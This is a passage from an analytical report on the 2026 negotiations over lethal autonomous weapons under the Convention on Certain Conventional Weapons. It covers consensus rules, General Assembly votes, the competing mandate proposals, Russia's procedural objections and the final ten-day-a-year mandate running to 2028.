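The main argument for consensus is that rules on weapons are of little use unless the states that have the weapons follow them. Sandoz explains in *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2010) that negotiators hoped governments that had accepted a text would later be more willing to join it. Some officials Blanchard and Goussac interviewed also considered a consensus text more legitimate than one adopted by majority vote. The Group's main advantage over any alternative is that China, India, Russia and the United States take part.

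Jean Pictet, the Red Cross's vice-president, made a similar case in 1976. He preferred modest results with general agreement to projects that "look dazzling on paper" but are worthless in practice. But states may still not join a treaty after agreeing to its text. Sandoz notes that some states demanded major concessions in exchange for consensus, got them, and then failed to ratify the weakened text.

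In 1995 the parties banned blinding laser weapons, which several countries had developed but none had used in battle. The ICRC (2026) cites this ban as proof that states can act early. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because few armies had much to lose by giving up those lasers. The ICRC's own *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes autonomous weapons as already here and spreading fast.

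Landmines were harder to agree on. About twenty states at first wanted a total ban, and forty did by the end, but several military powers refused. Negotiators missed their deadline in October 1995 and needed two more sessions before they agreed on tighter restrictions in May 1996. Some states that favoured a ban accepted these restrictions because they knew a ban could not get consensus.

The parties to the Convention have not agreed on a new ban or restriction for a particular type of weapon since the mine rules of May 1996. They have adopted other rules since then, although critics sometimes say the Convention has produced none for thirty years. In 2001 the parties extended the Convention to civil wars, and in 2003 they adopted Protocol V, which created binding duties to clear unexploded munitions. Protocol V grew out of concern about cluster bombs, and states agreed on cleaning up after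 such weapons because they could not agree on banning them.

### Ways around the rule

Under Article 8, any party may propose a protocol on a category of weapons that the existing protocols do not cover. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties whether to hold a conference. If a majority agrees, he must convene one promptly and invite every state, so no single state could prevent the conference from meeting. A majority is now 65 parties (Stop Killer Robots, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026), and 70 had already declared support for negotiations by September 2026. Those 70 would still have to agree to this procedure, and some may prefer not to provoke the military powers.

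Article 8 says that protocols are adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", so the conference would probably still need consensus to adopt one. The article also provides for the "full participation of all States represented", so an objection might come from a state that is not a party to the Convention.

The majority could argue that "manner" means only adoption by an international conference, and that nothing in the Convention forbids such a conference from voting. The text leaves room for this reading, but practice since 1980 is against it. The conference would also have to begin by adopting voting rules over the objections of the states that would lose their veto. Article 8 thus gives the majority a reliable way to start negotiations, but it is doubtful that they could use it to finish them. Using Article 8 would keep the work within the Convention, and a state that wanted to stop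 it would have to reject a finished treaty in public.

Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly has passed a resolution on LAWS every year since 2023, and its requests have become more direct.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
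| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| October 2026 (First Committee) | 163 | 5 | 9 | "Advance to negotiations" under the Convention |

The October 2026 vote took place in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, before the full Assembly considered the text. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The same five states and Burundi had opposed the 2025 resolution.

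Moving the talks to New York would bring in countries that have no diplomats in Geneva, and subjects the Group mostly leaves aside, such as policing and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. Ninety-six states attended the consultations in New York in May 2025. The General Assembly could also set up treaty negotiations by majority vote. But its resolutions do not oblige states to take part, and some officials told Blanchard and Goussac that large majorities can give a false impression of agreement. Most of the 163 governments have not asked for a new forum. They voted to ask the Convention to start negotiating, even though Russia or the United States can object there.

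Campaigners often cite landmines and cluster munitions as precedents for negotiating a separate treaty outside the Convention. After the disappointing mine rules of 1996, about a hundred states negotiated separately and adopted a complete ban in September 1997. Another group of states did the same after Protocol V and adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008. Both treaties ban production, transfer and stockpiling as well as use, and require states to destroy their stocks. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had produced nothing comparable for either weapon.

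A separate treaty on LAWS could likewise include the ban on targeting people, without its supporters having to trade it away for Russian or American consent. But the states most likely to use these weapons could stay outside the treaty. Sandoz thinks the mine treaty has had an undeniable impact even so, partly because its large membership gives it authority. Campaigners could also point to many thousands of mine victims every year, but they have no comparable toll to cite for autonomous weapons.

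States can also leave such a treaty when they feel threatened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have announced their withdrawal from the mine ban treaty, citing national security.

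## The 2026 Review Conference and the new mandate

The Group's mandate ran until the end of 2026, and the main business of the Seventh Review Conference was to replace it. The parties met in Geneva from 16 November, with the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presiding. They were due to finish on Friday 20 November but continued until shortly before dawn on Saturday.

### The competing proposals

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the fastest timetable. Under their plan, as Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), the Group would have negotiated for twenty-five days over three sessions in 2027 and given the parties a draft protocol late that year. The negotiators would have decided which weapons to ban, starting from the elements the Group adopted in September.

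Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a slower timetable in his draft mandate of 23 October. It also aimed at a protocol, but by 2028, with fifteen days of talks each year. That was five more days of negotiation than the seven states wanted, spread over twice the time. According to Løvold, a clear majority backed his plan early in the conference week, while about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

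Britain, France and Germany preferred to start negotiating and settle the instrument's legal status later. Governments may find it easier to accept a binding rule once they have seen its text. The risk for supporters of a treaty was that a state could spend two years weakening the text in return for its agreement and then refuse to make it binding.

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States proposed that the Group spend five years on a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. American officials argued that states could revise such a document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratifications. They also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on LAWS. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず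 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarizes the working paper.

The argument about revision is fair, since states took until 1996 to tighten the mine rules they had written in 1980, but the argument about speed is weaker, because the American timetable was the slowest proposed. If twenty states had ratified the seven states' protocol quickly, it could have been in force before the first version of the American document was due.

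| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

### Russia's objection to observers

Russia had used the opening formalities of earlier meetings to seek limits on non-governmental groups. Løvold reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the European Union as well this time. The EU attends as an observer, and the dispute was about whether and when it could speak. Its member governments could still have spoken for themselves, but Russia was expected to object to the general practice of letting observer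 organisations speak, which the Red Cross and the campaign groups depend on.

In a working paper of November 2025, Australia (2025) and 49 other states, most of them European, had already expressed deep concern about attempts to restrict observers. The United States had opposed Russia's proposal on speaking rights in 2024 but did not join the paper.

Russia blocked the agenda on the opening Monday, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted the agenda or the rules of procedure. Russia's objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, Reuters reported in The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), and the parties did the decisive bargaining in private.

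The conference's problems went beyond LAWS. According to 日本時事新聞, the final document records that the parties could not formally review how the Convention and its protocols were working, which is the purpose of a review conference. They also left out the introductory part of the final declaration because they disagreed about it. The document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons.

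The parties could still take decisions, because no state objected to the final document itself. Russia could have used the procedural dispute to prevent any new mandate. Instead, as in 2023, it obstructed the meeting but let the Group continue.

### The count of 98 states

Support for a treaty was still broad. At the midpoint of the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published a tally titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The title overstates the count, which also included states that were only open to a binding protocol.

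Press reports gave similar totals but differed on what the countries supported. Reuters wrote that around 100 countries backed binding rules within a short time. Swissinfo, excerpted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, wrote that nearly 100 had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban. Only about a dozen states endorsed the one-year deadline, so these figures are better evidence that states would accept a treaty than that they agreed on how quickly to write one.

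The count of 98 is still a better guide to the conference than the 130 campaigners cite for general support. The Convention has only 128 parties, so the larger figure must include countries outside it. If most of the 98 are parties, they could easily have called a treaty conference under Article 8, but they had no way to outvote anyone.

### The last two days of drafting

Løvold, who favours a treaty, gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed. By Thursday evening the main parts of Schialer's draft were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed. One suggestion replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs in the United Nations text of the 2023 mandate. This would have returned the Group to something very like the task it had just finished. Another suggestion replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments", which would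 have allowed a set of guidelines. States had also qualified the sentence on purpose so that the text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". This kept the legal form of a protocol, but nobody seemed to know what the term meant. The Convention is already a framework whose protocols contain the rules. A framework protocol might have contained only general principles and left the rules to another agreement.

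The treaty's supporters then made one concession after another. The draft briefly returned to a plain "protocol", then changed to an instrument mixing binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol". The legal form was no longer certain, but a state that wanted guidelines would still have had to argue against an agreed default. The next version dropped the presumption and kept only "binding and non-binding elements", which meant that at least part of the result would have been binding.

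At about two in the morning, the draft text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer mentioned a binding instrument, and it had moved close to the British, French and German idea of negotiating first. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the Convention's full title contains almost the same phrase. By 3.30, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

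Other sources confirm parts of this sequence. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that Thöni told AFP some countries had objected to "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate". On Friday evening, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal and that Russia was among the states stalling. The Guardian also attributed the failure to Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

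Løvold's account is the only source for the intermediate drafts and for the report that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected that the claim was a tactic.

Losing the word "negotiate" probably mattered less than the hours spent on it suggest. "Elaborate" can describe drafting a treaty, as it did in 2019, when a Russian-sponsored General Assembly resolution set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. But a mandate to "elaborate" does not always lead to a treaty. The 2021 Review Conference told the Group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW 2022), and no treaty negotiations followed. The loss of "binding" and of "prohibitions and restrictions" was more serious, because those words would have partly settled the force and content of the result.

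### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

In the final document, the parties endorsed the September elements and told the Group to use them as the basis for an instrument, again without prejudging its nature. According to 日本時事新聞, the instrument is to spell out the principles and requirements of IHL that apply to LAWS and how states should implement them. The Group will examine how existing law applies, what measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs to be codified and developed. In its report, the Group must then recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

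The Group will meet for ten days a year, and its 2027 sessions will run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. Its chair will brief the parties on progress at their meeting of 10 to 12 November 2027, and the Group will submit its report to their meeting in 2028. Ten days of meetings will cost an estimated $348,700. The parties also agreed to add one full-time employee to the unit that supports the Convention's work.

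The outcome combines Schialer's end date with the American number of meeting days. The Group will meet for twenty days in total, whereas the seven states wanted twenty-five in 2027 alone. Its task is more demanding than before, because the new mandate calls for an instrument and the 2023 mandate called only for the elements of one.

The Group will also have to return to the old argument about whether existing law is enough, because its work now formally includes whether to develop that law. The seven states had wanted negotiators to deal with such disagreements while drafting, instead of repeating the discussion.

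The Group must agree by consensus on which legal form to recommend, so a state that opposes a protocol can block that recommendation. If the Group does recommend a protocol, the state can still object when the parties decide whether to adopt it. A state that wants a protocol can block a recommendation for guidelines, but that would leave it with no instrument.

### Reactions

Thöni called the deal a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. He told AFP that the work ahead should establish "which weapons can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which ones states could regulate instead. This is the two-tier approach, although the parties had removed "prohibitions and restrictions" from the text only hours earlier. His reading of the mandate has some basis, because the September elements include a prohibition on weapons that armies cannot use lawfully. In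 a press release that Ziegler reproduces, the Swiss foreign ministry also welcomed "a significant step forward". Switzerland had presided over the conference, so it had reason to present the result favourably.

The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules, but saw a strong signal in the overwhelming majority that had supported negotiations. In a working paper for the conference, it had pointed out that the Group's elements mostly confirm general principles of IHL. It wanted a protocol to add bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The Group can discuss both bans under its new mandate but does not have to include either.

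Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Løvold reported in October that the coalition was urging states to reject any mandate that did not specify an outcome, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources". By that standard, the treaty's supporters should have blocked the decision. They had the same veto as Russia, but using it would have left the Group without a mandate. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which is believable given Thursday's bracketed text.

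Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, was harsher and called the outcome an "empty agreement". That is too strong, since the Group now has a text to write, a deadline and a question about legal form to answer. But his other complaint, that the talks could drag on for years, is harder to dismiss because the parties have set a date for a report but not for adopting rules.

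Løvold concluded that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. This is truer of Russia than of the United States, which had asked for an explicitly non-binding result and five years to produce it, and got neither. Both countries kept their veto over any binding rules. In October a State Department spokesman had declined to comment on Schialer's draft, and the Russian mission in Geneva had not answered Løvold's request. The American working paper is therefore a better guide to what Washington wanted than second-hand reports from the closed sessions.

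Løvold believes states serious about rules will now have to pursue them outside the Convention. Some observers and former military officials suggested to Reuters only that states should be prepared to consider a separate process. Belgium, one of the seven states behind the one-year plan, had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the Convention.
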